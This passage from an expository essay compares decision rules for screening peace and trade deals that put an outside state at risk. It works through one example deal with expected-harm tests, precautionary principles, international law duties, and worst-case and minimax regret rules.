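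One compromise is to use the calculation to write simple rules in advance. Frontier Economics reports that Jacques Crémer and two co-authors, who advised the European Commission, warned against estimating the harm from errors case by case and preferred general legal tests that favour the less harmful error. A treaty committee could similarly require any ceasefire that frees an army near a third state's border to include protection for that state. Such a rule would sometimes lead to the wrong decision, but forecasters could not change that decision by moving a probability from 0.24 to 0.26.

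### Rare catastrophes

A very small probability can dominate the sum if the harm is large enough. Suppose D also had a one-in-a-thousand chance of setting off a regional war that would cause 10,000 units of harm. That would add 10 units to the expected harm, and D would fail the net test with a total of 16. If the chance were one in ten thousand, which no forecaster can reliably tell apart from one in a thousand, it would add only 1 unit and D would pass with 7.

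In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a trip at the speed limit carries a one-in-a-million risk of death, and driving at 80% of the limit halves that risk. Arriving quickly is worth 1 unit, arriving a little later is worth 0.9, and dying is worth −1 million. The expected value is about 0 at the speed limit and 0.4 at the lower speed, so the driver should slow down. Yet most people drive at the limit, and Beckers and colleagues assume they would still prefer to after seeing these numbers.

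Probability weighting can bring the calculation into line with such preferences by adjusting each probability before adding up the harms. If the adjusted chance of a fatal crash is zero, the calculation favors the faster speed. But people sometimes overweight small risks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, which significantly increased the number of deaths. Probability weighting can describe both reactions, so it is a poor guide to which one a screener should imitate.

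Rounding small risks down to zero is especially dangerous for a committee that handles many deals. If it cleared 1,000 deals, each with an independent one-in-2,000 chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 39%. The OECD defends attention to unlikely harms by noting that it makes sense to ask airport passengers not to leave suitcases unattended, even though almost all unattended suitcases are harmless.

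The more useful response is to apply the same scrutiny to the no-deal baseline. Continued fighting could also set off a regional war. If the chance of such a war is one in a thousand with or without D, it drops out of the sum. If D lowers the chance from two in a thousand to one in a thousand, that reduction adds 10 units to the gain. A rare catastrophe may then still dominate the sum, but it would count in favour of clearing the deal.

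### Losses that C never agreed to

The net test lets a gain of 10 units for the parties outweigh an expected loss of 6 for C, which gets no share of the gain and never agreed to the risk. Beckers and colleagues illustrate the problem with Billy, a healthy man walking past a hospital where five patients will die without transplants. The hospital could save all five by killing him for his organs. Adding up the utilities favours killing him, but almost everyone would reject that conclusion.

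Their alternative is to measure harm against a default, meaning a level of well-being that a person can reasonably expect. Let u be the utility of what actually happens to someone, u′ the utility of what would have happened under another choice, and d the default. If the choice caused the outcome, the harm is

max(0, min(d, u′) − u).

Harm is how far an outcome falls below the default, or below the alternative outcome if that is lower. If everyone's default is their current state of health, taking Billy's organs harms him and leaving him alone harms nobody, so leaving him alone is the least harmful choice.

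Minimising expected harm can conflict with maximising expected utility, even for one person. Suppose a patient can take a drug that keeps her stable, with a utility of 0.5, or have an operation with a 90% chance of a full cure (utility 1) and a 10% chance of death (utility 0). The operation has the higher expected utility, 0.9. If she has grown used to the drug and harm is measured from a default of 0.5, the drug does no harm and the operation has an expected harm of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the drug minimises expected harm. If her default is perfect health, the drug has a harm of 0.5 and the operation has an expected harm of only 0.1, so the operation is the better choice under both rules.

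The default is just as important for D. Let C's default be its present safety:

| Default for the warring parties | Expected harm if the screener clears D | Expected harm if the screener blocks D | Least harmful choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued war | 6 | 0 | Block |
| Peace on D's terms | 6 | 10 | Clear |

Expected utility favours clearing D in both rows, by 4 units. If war is the default, minimising harm would mean blocking any deal that carried any risk to an outsider, because people who die as the war continues would not count as harmed. Beckers and colleagues reject a similar default in medicine, where it would imply that a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. Their objection seems right for peace deals too, but it is less persuasive for trade deals, because exporters have a weaker claim to a tariff cut than civilians have to safety.

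Beckers and colleagues also propose a penalty for concentrating harm on one group. The screener adds a fixed amount to the total if the average harm within an identifiable group exceeds the average for everyone by a set margin. With a penalty of 5 units for concentrating harm on C, D's expected harm would rise from 6 to 11 and the deal would fail. If blocking D would leave the villagers near the front line to suffer most of the harm from the war, blocking it would incur the penalty too. The two penalties would cancel, and the screener would again compare the sums.

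The parties could also answer the objection by paying C. They could offer C its expected loss of 6 units in advance and keep the other 4. If C freely accepted, it would have consented to the risk. But if the attack came, C would have only 6 units to cover a loss of 40, and the parties' gain of 10 would be too small to cover the rest.

A fund that pooled many deals could do so. A hundred deals like D would bring in 1,000 units and, at a probability of 0.15, would harm about 15 outsiders, whose losses would total 600. At 0.40 the losses would reach 1,600 and the fund would run out of money. It would break even at 0.25, which is also the net test's threshold. In effect, a deal passes the net test if the winners could afford to compensate the losers, even if they never pay. C therefore has good reason to oppose a deal that passes the test unless someone has set up the fund, and even full payment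 could not replace the people killed in an attack.

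## Precautionary rules

A precautionary rule restricts an act once serious harm is plausible, without waiting for proof, so it does not need the single probability that an expected-harm test requires. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2003) reports that West Germany based its environmental policy on this idea in the mid-1970s and that versions of it had appeared in at least 14 international documents by 2003. Supporters often cite asbestos. Regulators disregarded its danger because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease, and the proof came too late to prevent severe damage.

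### The parts of the rule

The philosopher Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, describes any precautionary rule as a "tripod" with three adjustable parts. The harm condition sets how serious a threat must be, the knowledge condition sets how good the evidence for it must be, and the precaution is the action to take when a threat meets both conditions. Many versions add a burden of proof, which sets who must produce the evidence. The table adapts examples of the three parts from a review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* and adds the burden of proof.

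| Part | Weak setting | Strong setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harm condition | The deal could do C catastrophic or irreversible damage | The deal could harm C at all |
| Knowledge condition | Similar deals have led to attacks before | Nobody has ruled out an attack |
| Response | Study the deal further, or add safeguards | Block the deal |
| Burden of proof | Objectors must show that the deal is dangerous | The parties must show that it is safe |

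The usual example of a weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development. Where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", governments may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against environmental harm. Read strictly, this rules out only one reason for inaction. Sunstein calls such versions truistic but useful, because some people do demand certainty. In one survey, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until we are sure it is a problem.

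About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version in 1998 at Wingspread, in Wisconsin. It covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, calls for precautionary measures even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The rest of the statement, which critics seldom quote, says the process of applying the principle must include "potentially affected parties" and examine every alternative, "including no action" (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Precautionary Principles*). A treaty committee that followed the whole text would have to hear from C and consider what would happen if the committee blocked the deal.

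Clarke (2009) points out in *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle* that the strength of the Wingspread version depends on what the proponent must prove. If D's parties only have to show that its gain exceeds its expected harm on the best estimate of 0.15, they succeed, because the break-even probability is 0.25. If they have to show this for the whole forecast range, they fail, because the range extends to 0.40. If they have to show that D carries no risk of serious harm, they also fail, as would the parties to almost any peace deal.

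If objectors instead had to show that the probability of harm was above 0.25 across the whole range, they would fail too, because the range starts at 0.05. Whenever the break-even probability lies inside the range, whoever bears this burden loses. Parties who must show that their deal is safe also have a reason to investigate the risk, while parties who can rely on the objectors' ignorance may prefer not to.

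### A strong and a weak rule for deal D

A committee could take its strong rule from the final declaration of a 1994 European conference on threats to the seas. Under that declaration, if the worst case is serious enough, "even a small amount of doubt" about safety is enough to stop an activity. D's worst case is a loss of 40 units for C, and the evidence suggests its probability could be as high as 0.40, so the committee would block D. It would also block D if the probability range were 0.01 to 0.02, even though the expected harm would be less than 1 unit. A gain of 1,000 units wouldn't change the decision either, because the rule is based only on possible harm.

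A weak rule modelled on Rio would let D go ahead with cost-effective safeguards. Suppose the parties could put observers on C's border for 2 units, and that this would halve the probability of an attack. At the point forecast, the observers would reduce C's expected loss by 3 units, so D's net gain would rise from 4 units to 5. The observers would increase D's net gain whenever the original probability of an attack is above 0.10.

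The committee still doesn't know whether the probability is above 0.10, but a mistake about observers does much less damage than a mistake about the whole deal. If the true probability is 0.05, requiring observers wastes 1 unit, while blocking D would give up 8.

The legal scholar Richard Stewart, cited by Sunstein, distinguishes other rules between these two by the response they require. One requires a margin of safety, which for D might mean freeing fewer troops than the number that analysts think would endanger C. Another requires the best available protective technology, unless the proponent can show no appreciable risk. Sunstein suggests matching the response to the evidence, so that weak evidence leads to more research and stronger evidence to disclosure or controls.

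### When every option triggers the rule

Sunstein objects mainly to strong versions, which he argues give no guidance because they forbid every option, including doing nothing. Long safety trials protect patients from bad drugs but keep good drugs from people who may die without them. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. Strict limits on arsenic in tap water may cost so much that people dig private wells, which can contain even more arsenic. In *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making*, Sunstein (2005) lists war among the principle's possible applications and finds the principle paralysing there too.

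So far, the example has assumed that C is safe if the screener blocks D. Suppose instead that without the deal the fighting could spill over into C, as wars often do, and that D would remove this danger by ending the fighting. The table measures both losses relative to C's present safety.

| Option | Possible loss to C | Probability | Expected loss to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign D | 40 | 0.05 to 0.40 | 2 to 16 |
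| No deal | 30 | 0.10 to 0.50 | 3 to 15 |

If the rule forbids any option with a plausible chance of an outsider losing 20 units or more, it forbids both signing and not signing. Delay doesn't help, because the fighting continues. The philosopher Martin Peterson has proposed a rule that excludes any option with a chance, however small, of an outcome below some fixed level. If that level were a loss of 20 units, his rule would exclude every option.

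The contradiction remains even if we count only the harm that D adds to the no-deal baseline. D could raise C's expected loss by as much as 13 units (16 − 3) or lower it by as much as 13 (15 − 2). Signing could plausibly leave C much worse off than not signing, and the reverse is equally plausible.

Under the net test, D passes when 10 + 30q is greater than 40p, where q is the probability of spillover without the deal. Once q exceeds 0.20, D passes at every value of p in its forecast range. Even at q = 0.10, the break-even value of p rises from 0.25 to 0.325. Blocking D is better only if the probability of an attack after the deal is near the top of its plausible range and the probability of spillover without the deal is near the bottom of its own. This supports Sunstein's advice to weigh all the risks on both sides.

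Sunstein also has a psychological explanation for why strong precaution seems to work in practice. People dislike losses from the status quo more than they value equal gains, and they focus on dangers that come easily to mind. A screener who has just read a forecast of an attack on C may therefore give too little weight to the harm from the continuing war.

### Replies to the objection

A common reply is to ignore threats that fall below a minimum standard of evidence, so that a fanciful catastrophe cannot trigger the rule. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that many writers want such a standard, which one calls an "anti-paranoia requirement". The standard is sensible, but Steel points out that the contradiction returns whenever the precaution's own dangers also meet it. That happens here, because both dangers to C are realistic.

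Another reply is that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. On this view, clearing D would expose C to harm, while blocking it would merely fail to rescue C from the war. Steel answers that a government that imposes a regulation is also acting. His answer is convincing for a committee that forbids a deal, because any spillover that follows partly results from its decision. It is less convincing for a mediator who only declines to help.

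According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner restricts precaution to cases that meet four conditions. The decision-makers must have no knowledge of the probabilities, or only extremely unreliable knowledge. They must care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees. The options they reject must have unacceptable possible outcomes, and all the outcomes they consider must be realistic. In such cases, Gardiner recommends the option whose worst result is least bad.

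Deal D fails the second condition even in the original example. Blocking it keeps C safe, but people living through the war care a great deal about the 10 units that peace would bring. When the war can spill over, blocking no longer guarantees an acceptable minimum either, since C could lose 30 units. Gardiner's rule therefore does not apply to D. This avoids a contradiction, but Clarke objects that the rule covers far fewer cases than supporters of strong precaution want.

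The rule would apply to a trade deal that brought the parties almost nothing and had an unknown but realistic chance of ruining a neighbour. Steel objects that such decisions are easy and that many other rules would give the same answer.

### Steel's test of consistency

Official guidance has moved towards proportionate responses. The European Commission's guidelines of 2000, for example, call for examining the costs and benefits of both action and inaction. Steel defines proportionality more precisely by two requirements, consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the rule that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means that a screener with several consistent precautions to choose from should prefer the less costly ones. Steel applies the consistency requirement to preemptive war. If no version of the rule could consistently recommend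 the 2003 invasion of Iraq, precaution could not justify it.

To find a suitable version of the rule, Steel starts with a safety target and counts any failure to meet it as harm. He then picks the least demanding knowledge condition that still gives consistent advice. Suppose the target is that C should lose no more than 25 units, which both signing and not signing could miss. If the rule forbids any option whose probability of missing the target could be as high as 0.30, it forbids both. The advice becomes consistent only when the cut-off rises above 0.40. The rule then forbids continued war, which has an upper limit of 0.50, and allows D, so the precaution in this case is to sign.

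If the target is that C should lose no more than 35 units, only signing could cause a larger loss, so the rule blocks D. Steel's method therefore removes the contradiction, but the verdict depends on whether C could bear a loss of 30 units. C is probably the best judge of that, which is a good reason to consult it. With the first target, the verdict also depends on the difference between 0.40 and 0.50, which no forecaster can reliably establish.

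Amending the deal to put observers on the border makes the first result more secure, because it lowers the highest plausible probability of an attack from 0.40 to 0.20. Any cut-off above 0.20 and up to 0.40 then forbids both continued war and the original deal but allows the amended one. The screener no longer has to rely on a difference of 0.10 between two uncertain forecasts.

A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises two problems with Steel's approach. The first is that words such as "catastrophic" and "irreversible" remain vague. Steel calls the effects of climate change catastrophic because they could severely harm many millions of people, but does not apply the word to a loss of 1% to 3.5% of world output from a carbon tax. The reviewer accepts both judgments but finds no general standard that supports them.

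The other problem is double counting. Steel wants caution to influence how scientists judge evidence as well as how regulators act on it. In the original example, suppose forecasters raise the probability of harm from 0.15 to 0.20 to be safe, and the committee then multiplies C's losses by 1.5:

| Adjustment | Weighted expected harm | Verdict against a gain of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters raise the probability to 0.20 | 8 | Clear |
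| Committee multiplies C's losses by 1.5 | 9 | Clear |
| Both | 12 | Block |

Neither adjustment alone would block D, and the committee might not know that the forecasters had made theirs. It would be better for forecasters to report what they believe and for the committee to add any extra caution openly.

### Outcomes that nobody has listed

All these versions deal with threats someone has thought of. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, also consider outcomes nobody has foreseen. Standard decision theory starts from a list of possible states of the world and treats anything off the list as impossible. Their theory instead gives each listed state a degree of membership, from 0 for impossible to 1 for full membership. Unlike probabilities, these degrees need not add up to 1. They also add a single "residual" state, which covers everything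 missing from the list and has its own degree of membership.

One of Dominitz and Manski's examples shows why a list can be incomplete. Two economists used three theories to model what the US Federal Reserve might have believed about the economy from 1960 onwards. Economists had not yet developed two of these theories in 1960, so the modellers gave each a starting probability of 0.01. Dominitz and Manski think both theories belonged in a residual state at that time.

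Nobody can know how well each option would turn out in the residual state, so Dominitz and Manski put bounds on the difference. Let A be the deal's advantage over no deal, added up over the listed states after multiplying each by its degree of membership. Let m be the residual state's degree of membership, and suppose that in that state no deal would be better by at least L units and at most U. Then:

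- the deal is the better choice if A ≥ m × U;
- no deal is the better choice if A ≤ m × L;
- anywhere in between, the comparison gives no verdict.

In the original example, the listed states could be three possible probabilities of harm to C. In this illustration, 0.15 has a membership of 1, and 0.05 and 0.40 have a membership of 0.5 each. The deal's advantage is 4 units at 0.15, 8 at 0.05 and −6 at 0.40, so A = 4 + 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 6 = 5. If unforeseen events would make the deal worse than no deal by 20 to 100 units, the rule favors the deal when m is 0.05 or less, favors no deal when m is 0.25 or more, and gives no answer in between.

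Dominitz and Manski derive a similar condition for minimax regret, which picks the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. With these numbers, minimax regret rejects the deal once m reaches 0.04, so precaution is chosen far more easily under this rule.

The method shows what a precautionary argument has to assume, but it doesn't supply the numbers. Dominitz and Manski concede that people may struggle to assign a degree of membership to the residual state, and they have not yet tested how real decision-makers would assign one.

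### Whether the deal or the war has more unknowns

The calculation also assumes that the deal carries the risk of bad surprises and that no deal is the safe option. This is reasonable for many trade deals. Without the deal, exporters would keep paying familiar tariffs, while a new agreement might affect outsiders in ways that nobody has modelled.

With peace deals, it is much harder to say which option is safer. Forecasters rely heavily on recent patterns of fighting, so they may know more about the next few months of a war than about the first few months of a peace. Over five years, though, a war can draw in new states or bring down a government. If unforeseen events could make either option worse than the other by up to 100 units, L becomes −100. Since A is 5, it cannot be less than or equal to m × L. When the screener adds up the weighted advantages, the residual state therefore can't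 make blocking the better choice, and can only leave the screener without an answer if m is large enough.

A screener who wants to block a peace deal because of unknown dangers should have a specific reason, beyond the deal's novelty, to think that peace is less predictable than war.

### What international law asks of the parties

International law gives outsiders some protection but does not provide a general screen for deals. Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty cannot create duties or rights for a state without its consent. Deal D therefore could not oblige C to disarm or take in refugees. But the rule covers only C's legal rights and duties, so D could still free up the army that later invades C.

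States also have a duty to prevent significant environmental harm to others. The *Trail Smelter* case of 1941, about fumes crossing the border between Canada and the United States, was an early statement of this duty. The tribunal held that no state may let its territory be used in a way that causes such injury if the consequences are serious and there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury, which is a very demanding standard of knowledge.

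The present standard is more precautionary. In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice held that the duty arises as soon as there is a risk of significant harm. Whether a risk is significant depends on both its probability and its severity, and states must take more care as either increases. The Court also counted the precautionary approach among the guiding principles in the applicable law, according to *ICJ Advisory Opinion*, an Earth.Org article. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*, states owe the duty to protect the climate to the international community as a whole.

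The duty is one of due diligence, so whether a state has met it depends on the care the state takes. States must adopt suitable laws and enforce them, seek scientific information about the risk, and notify and consult others. They must also consider how their acts add to the effects of other activities, since many small contributions can together cause serious harm. The Court described the standard for limiting climate change as "stringent", according to a commentary from the University of Auckland.

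This resembles a weak precautionary rule, because it requires care and safeguards without forbidding every risky act. It also demands less of states with fewer resources. A government coming out of a long war might therefore owe its neighbours less care than a rich government would, even though its neighbours may be in more danger.

The duty is directly relevant to any extra forest clearing caused by a trade agreement such as the one between the EU and Mercosur. It would do little for C if the danger is an invasion. C would then have to rely on other law, such as the ban on the use of force, which applies to the attacking state and does not require anyone to screen the ceasefire beforehand.

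An older principle might help C if armed groups moved into land that an army had left under D and raided C from there. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the Court held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts against the rights of other states. C could invoke this principle against a government that knowingly let the raids continue.

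## Worst-case and regret rules

A precautionary rule needs cut-offs for how serious and how plausible a harm must be. Decision theorists have devised other rules that need neither cut-offs nor a single probability. The screener works out how badly each option could turn out, or how far it could fall short of the best alternative, and compares the results. These rules lead to different decisions on deal D, and small changes to the inputs can reverse some of those decisions.

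### The rules applied to deal D

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed the worst-case rule, or maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst possible result is least bad. If the screener clears D, the worst result is an attack on C, which leaves the world 30 units worse off than with no deal. If the screener blocks D, the result is 0, because no deal is the baseline. A screener following the rule therefore blocks D. The rule doesn't use the forecast, so the screener would block D even if the chance of an attack were one in a million.

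A later version uses the forecast range. The screener calculates each option's expected value at every probability in the range and compares the lowest values. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) developed the theory in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*. The expected value of clearing D runs from +8 to −6, and D fails again because −6 is below the 0 for blocking. If the range were 0.05 to 0.20, the lowest value would be +2 and D would pass.

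The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a compromise that mixes the best and worst cases. If the screener gives the worst case a weight of α and the best case the rest, clearing D is worth

α × (−6) + (1 − α) × 8 = 8 − 14α,

which is positive if α is below 8/14, or about 0.57. A committee that weights the two ends equally clears D by one unit. No evidence about C can show what α should be, because it expresses how cautious the committee wants to be. *Hoping for the best while preparing for the worst* (2024) gives an axiomatic basis for a related approach, which takes the worst expected value over one set of probabilities and the best over another. The two sets must overlap, which ensures that an option's pessimistic value never exceeds its optimistic one.

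Leonard Savage, whose axioms Ellsberg attacked, proposed minimax regret in 1951. The rule chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the gap between an option's result and the best result available in the same circumstances. Chu and Halpern, in *Great Expectations. Part II*, explain the idea with someone who chooses an option, then learns the true circumstances and may switch. If the option's largest regret is 2, switching can never gain more than 2.

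If the probability of harm to C is 0.05, clearing D is the better choice and blocking it forgoes 8 units. If the probability is 0.40, blocking is better and clearing loses 6. The largest regrets are 6 for clearing and 8 for blocking, so the rule clears D.

The screener could also calculate regret from outcomes instead of probabilities. Clearing D has a regret of 30 if C is attacked, and blocking it has a regret of 10 if C is not attacked, so the rule blocks D.

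| Rule | Clearing D | Blocking D | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | −30 | 0 | Block |
| Worst expected value in the range | −6 | 0 | Block |
| Equal mix of best and worst expected values | +1 | 0 | Clear |
| Largest regret over the range | 6 | 8 | Clear |
| Largest regret over outcomes | 30 | 10 | Block |

The two regret verdicts differ because each rule in effect uses a different probability of harm. With only two options, minimax regret over the range gives the same verdict as an expected-harm test at the midpoint of the range, here 0.225. Minimax regret over outcomes gives the same verdict as a test at 0.5. A forecast that limits the probability to 0.40 or less is evidence against 0.5, so a screener with a forecast worth using should calculate regret over the range.

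### Why planners prefer regret to the worst case

The worst-case rule's verdict can depend on a trivial difference. Suppose a regional war might break out whatever the screener does, leaving the world 1,000 units worse off if D is signed and 1,001 if it isn't. Wald's rule then clears D to save one unit in that war, even though an attack on C without a regional war would still do 30 units of harm. The regret rule avoids this problem. Blocking D has a regret of only 1 in the regional war, so the larger regrets in other scenarios determine the choice.

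*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) gives this as one reason planners of power stations and flood defences often use minimax regret. It also compares the two rules in simulated choices among three options with random costs between 0 and 1 in two equally likely scenarios. The average cost was 0.343 under the worst-case rule and 0.329 under minimax regret. Because the saving is only about 4% and real options do not have random costs, the comparison only weakly supports using regret.

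Manski favours minimax regret because it takes account of both kinds of mistake and the size of the loss from each. Conventional statistical tests do neither. They allow a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting the existing treatment in favour of a new one, and a 10% to 20% chance of wrongly keeping it, however much patients stand to lose. Similarly, Wald's rule takes account of the 30 units that a false clearance would lose but not the 10 that a false block would lose.

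Manski calls the choices these rules recommend "reasonable" rather than optimal. When neither option is better in every possible state of the world, nobody can prove which is better without knowing the true state.

### The scenarios that decide the answer

For deal D, the worst-case and regret rules use only the two ends of the forecast range. The forecasters could raise their best estimate from 0.15 to 0.35 without changing any verdict in the table. But if they raise the top of the range from 0.40 to 0.50, the largest regret from clearing D rises from 6 to 10. The largest regret from blocking D is still 8, so the regret rule now blocks it. The verdict changes once the top passes 0.45, as it does under a simple average over the range. Raising the top to 0.50 also makes it harder for D to pass the Hurwicz rule, which now clears D only if the weight on the worst case is below 0.44.

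Anderson and Zachary found the same sensitivity in a real decision about Britain's electricity supply. Each year the grid operator recommends how much generating capacity to secure for a future winter. Too little capacity risks power cuts, and too much wastes money. In its 2015 report, the operator valued unmet demand at £17,000 per megawatt-hour and extra capacity at £49,000 per megawatt. It considered five main scenarios and 14 minor ones, which varied factors such as winter severity, and used minimax regret to choose how much capacity to recommend.

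The two most extreme of the 19 scenarios, both minor ones, determined the answer of 47.8 gigawatts. The operator could have changed any of the other 17 without affecting the result, as long as none became more extreme than those two.

Anderson and Zachary proved that when a planner chooses a single quantity and the costs have a suitably regular shape, at most two scenarios determine the minimax regret choice. When the planner chooses *n* quantities, at most *n* + 1 do. The result doesn't extend to yes-or-no choices among separate projects, where more scenarios can matter. In one of their examples, a planner chooses which of three projects to approve under five scenarios. Minimax regret rejects all three, but dropping any one of the scenarios changes the choice.

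Planners like these rules partly because a public body can avoid disputes over probabilities. Anderson and Zachary reply that people then dispute which extreme scenarios to include instead. In response to the criticism, the grid operator tested its 2017 recommendation much more thoroughly, and it held up. In 2021 a government-appointed expert panel was still concerned about how extreme the two scenarios that decided the result were.

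Parties to a treaty would have a strong reason to fight over that list. Those who want D cleared would argue that 0.40 is unrealistic, and those who oppose it would look for a forecaster willing to defend 0.50. Neither side would gain anything by arguing about the best estimate of 0.15.

Anderson and Zachary suggest a compromise in which planners rank some scenarios by likelihood without giving exact probabilities. For D, the committee could treat 0.15 as the main scenario and judge that neither 0.05 nor 0.40 is more likely. The weight on 0.40 can then be at most one half, with the other half on 0.15. Clearing D has no regret at 0.15, so its largest expected regret falls from 6 to 3. The largest expected regret from blocking D falls from 8 to 6, the average of its regrets at 0.05 (8) and 0.15 (4).

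D now passes more easily. It would still pass if the top of the range were 0.50, with regrets of 5 and 6, and would fail only if the top exceeded 0.55. The worst expected value also improves, from −6 to −1, but the range-based worst-case rule still blocks D. One modest judgment about likelihood makes the regret verdict considerably more stable, though the parties could dispute that judgment too.

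### An option nobody chooses can change the verdict

Minimax regret has another weakness that the worst-case rule doesn't share. Suppose someone proposes a third option, a costly plan to disarm the party that might attack C. The plan wastes money if that party is peaceful and helps if the party is hostile. Let the plan be worth −10 units when the probability of harm under D is 0.05 and +5 units when that probability is 0.40.

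| Option | Value at 0.05 | Value at 0.40 | Regret at 0.05 | Regret at 0.40 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear D | +8 | −6 | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Block D | 0 | 0 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Disarmament plan | −10 | +5 | 18 | 0 | 18 |

The rule rejects the plan because it has the largest regret of the three. But adding the plan to the list changes the verdict on D from clear to block, even though D and C are unchanged.

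At a probability of 0.40, the plan adds 5 units to the regret of clearing D and 5 to the regret of blocking it, so the comparison between the two ought to stay the same. It changes because the rule uses only the largest regret of each option. The largest regret of clearing rises from 6 to 11, but the largest regret of blocking stays the same because it occurs at a probability of 0.05, where the plan has no effect.

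Savage's minimax regret rule violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding or changing an option should not alter the preference between two others. This is a known weakness, and Anderson and Zachary proved how easily someone could exploit it. If an option is strictly the best in even one scenario, adding a suitably designed extra option can make the rule select that option.

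Negotiators could also use this weakness to get a deal cleared. Suppose the top of D's range is 0.50, so that minimax regret blocks D because the largest regret is 10 for clearing it and 8 for blocking it. The parties then add a reckless version of D that frees twice as many troops, with twice the gain and twice the possible loss, so it is worth +16 at a probability of 0.05 and −20 at 0.50. The largest regrets become 10 for clearing D, 16 for blocking it and 20 for the reckless version. The committee rejects the reckless version and clears D, which may be what the parties wanted.

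A committee can limit such manoeuvres by fixing the list of options early and excluding any that nobody would carry out. Anderson and Zachary summarise work by the economist Jörg Stoye showing that an extra option can't change the verdict if, in every scenario, some option already on the list does at least as well. The committee should therefore pay most attention to late proposals that would be the best option in some scenario. These measures don't solve the whole problem, because the parties might be willing to sign the reckless version of D.

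Anderson and Zachary also consider measuring regret against the median option instead of the best one. This reduces what a proposer gains by exaggerating an option's results, because extreme values do not move a median. However, adding an option can still change the verdict on D with its original range. With only two options, the median is their average, so the largest regrets are 3 for clearing and 4 for blocking, and D passes. Adding the disarmament plan makes blocking the median option at both ends of the range. The largest regret for blocking then falls to 0, while that for clearing rises to 6, and D fails.

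Anderson and Zachary proved that this problem affects regret rules in general, so a small repair would not fix it. If there are at least three options, any regret-based rule that combines the regrets smoothly and respects the independence of irrelevant alternatives is equivalent to minimising expected cost under some set of probabilities. A committee that wants to avoid the problem must either return to probabilities or stop using regret.

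Minimax regret can also produce preferences that go round in a circle. Suppose three proposals have these costs, depending on which of three scenarios comes true:

| Proposal | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Y | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Z | 1 | 3 | 0 |

X can turn out at most 2 worse than Y, while Y can turn out 3 worse than X, so X beats Y when the committee compares only those two. For the same reason, Y beats Z and Z beats X. A chair who put the proposals to the committee in pairs could get any result by choosing the order.

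The verdict also depends on whether the committee considers deals together or separately. Suppose it has two deals exactly like D, both with the same unknown probability of harm. If it applies minimax regret to each deal separately, it clears both. If it applies the rule to the pair, the largest regret is 12 for clearing both, 16 for blocking both, and 8 for clearing only one, so it clears one and blocks the other. The committee would struggle to explain this to the parties whose deal it blocked, because the two deals are identical, though some people will see it as sensible hedging.

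### The worst-case rule and the status quo

The worst-case rule resists this kind of manipulation, but it often favours the status quo. Manski (2024) gives an extreme example in *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo*. A planner must choose between an existing policy and a proposed one, and wants the one that gives higher average well-being, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Everyone must vote, and each person votes for the policy that is better for them. The planner knows how well off people are now and how they voted, but not how much each would gain or lose.

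Suppose everyone is now at 0.6 and 70% vote for the proposal. Under the proposal, each supporter would be between 0.6 and 1 and each opponent between 0 and 0.6. The lowest possible average is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and the highest is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88.

| Share voting for the proposal | Lowest possible average | Highest possible average | Midpoint | Worst-case rule | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
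| 55% | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.58 | Keep | Keep |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.65 | Keep | Adopt |
| 99% | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.80 | Keep | Adopt |

The worst-case rule keeps the existing policy in every row. However large the majority, the supporters might gain almost nothing and the opponents might lose everything, so the lowest possible average is always below 0.6.

Minimax regret instead adopts the proposal if the midpoint between the lowest and highest averages is above 0.6. Manski shows that this happens whenever the share of votes for the proposal exceeds the present average well-being. A 55% majority is therefore not enough in this example, because people who are already well off have more to lose. He knows of no actual voting procedure in which the required majority rises with present well-being.

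The same logic applies to D. The midpoint of +8 and −6 is +1, so minimax regret clears D. If the top of the range is 0.50, the midpoint of +8 and −10 is −1, so the rule blocks D.

Evidence can influence a treaty committee more than it can influence Manski's planner, because good evidence could bring the top of D's range below 0.25. But the range-based worst-case rule would still block a version of D with a range from 0.01 to 0.26, where the expected value runs from +9.6 to only −0.4. Forecasters can seldom rule out a one-in-four chance of an attack when an army is about to become free, so the rule may come close to banning peace deals with stakes like D's.

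This bias arises because D's no-deal baseline has a certain value of 0. If the war could spill over into C, as in the variant used to test precautionary rules, the worst expected value is −15 for blocking the deal and −6 for clearing it, so the range-based rule favours clearing. Wald's original rule ranks the two options equally, because the worst outcome is −30 either way. If a committee assigns a fixed value to no deal only because nobody has studied the dangers of continued war, the range-based rule will usually block the deal as a result of that missing research.

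### Axioms for caution

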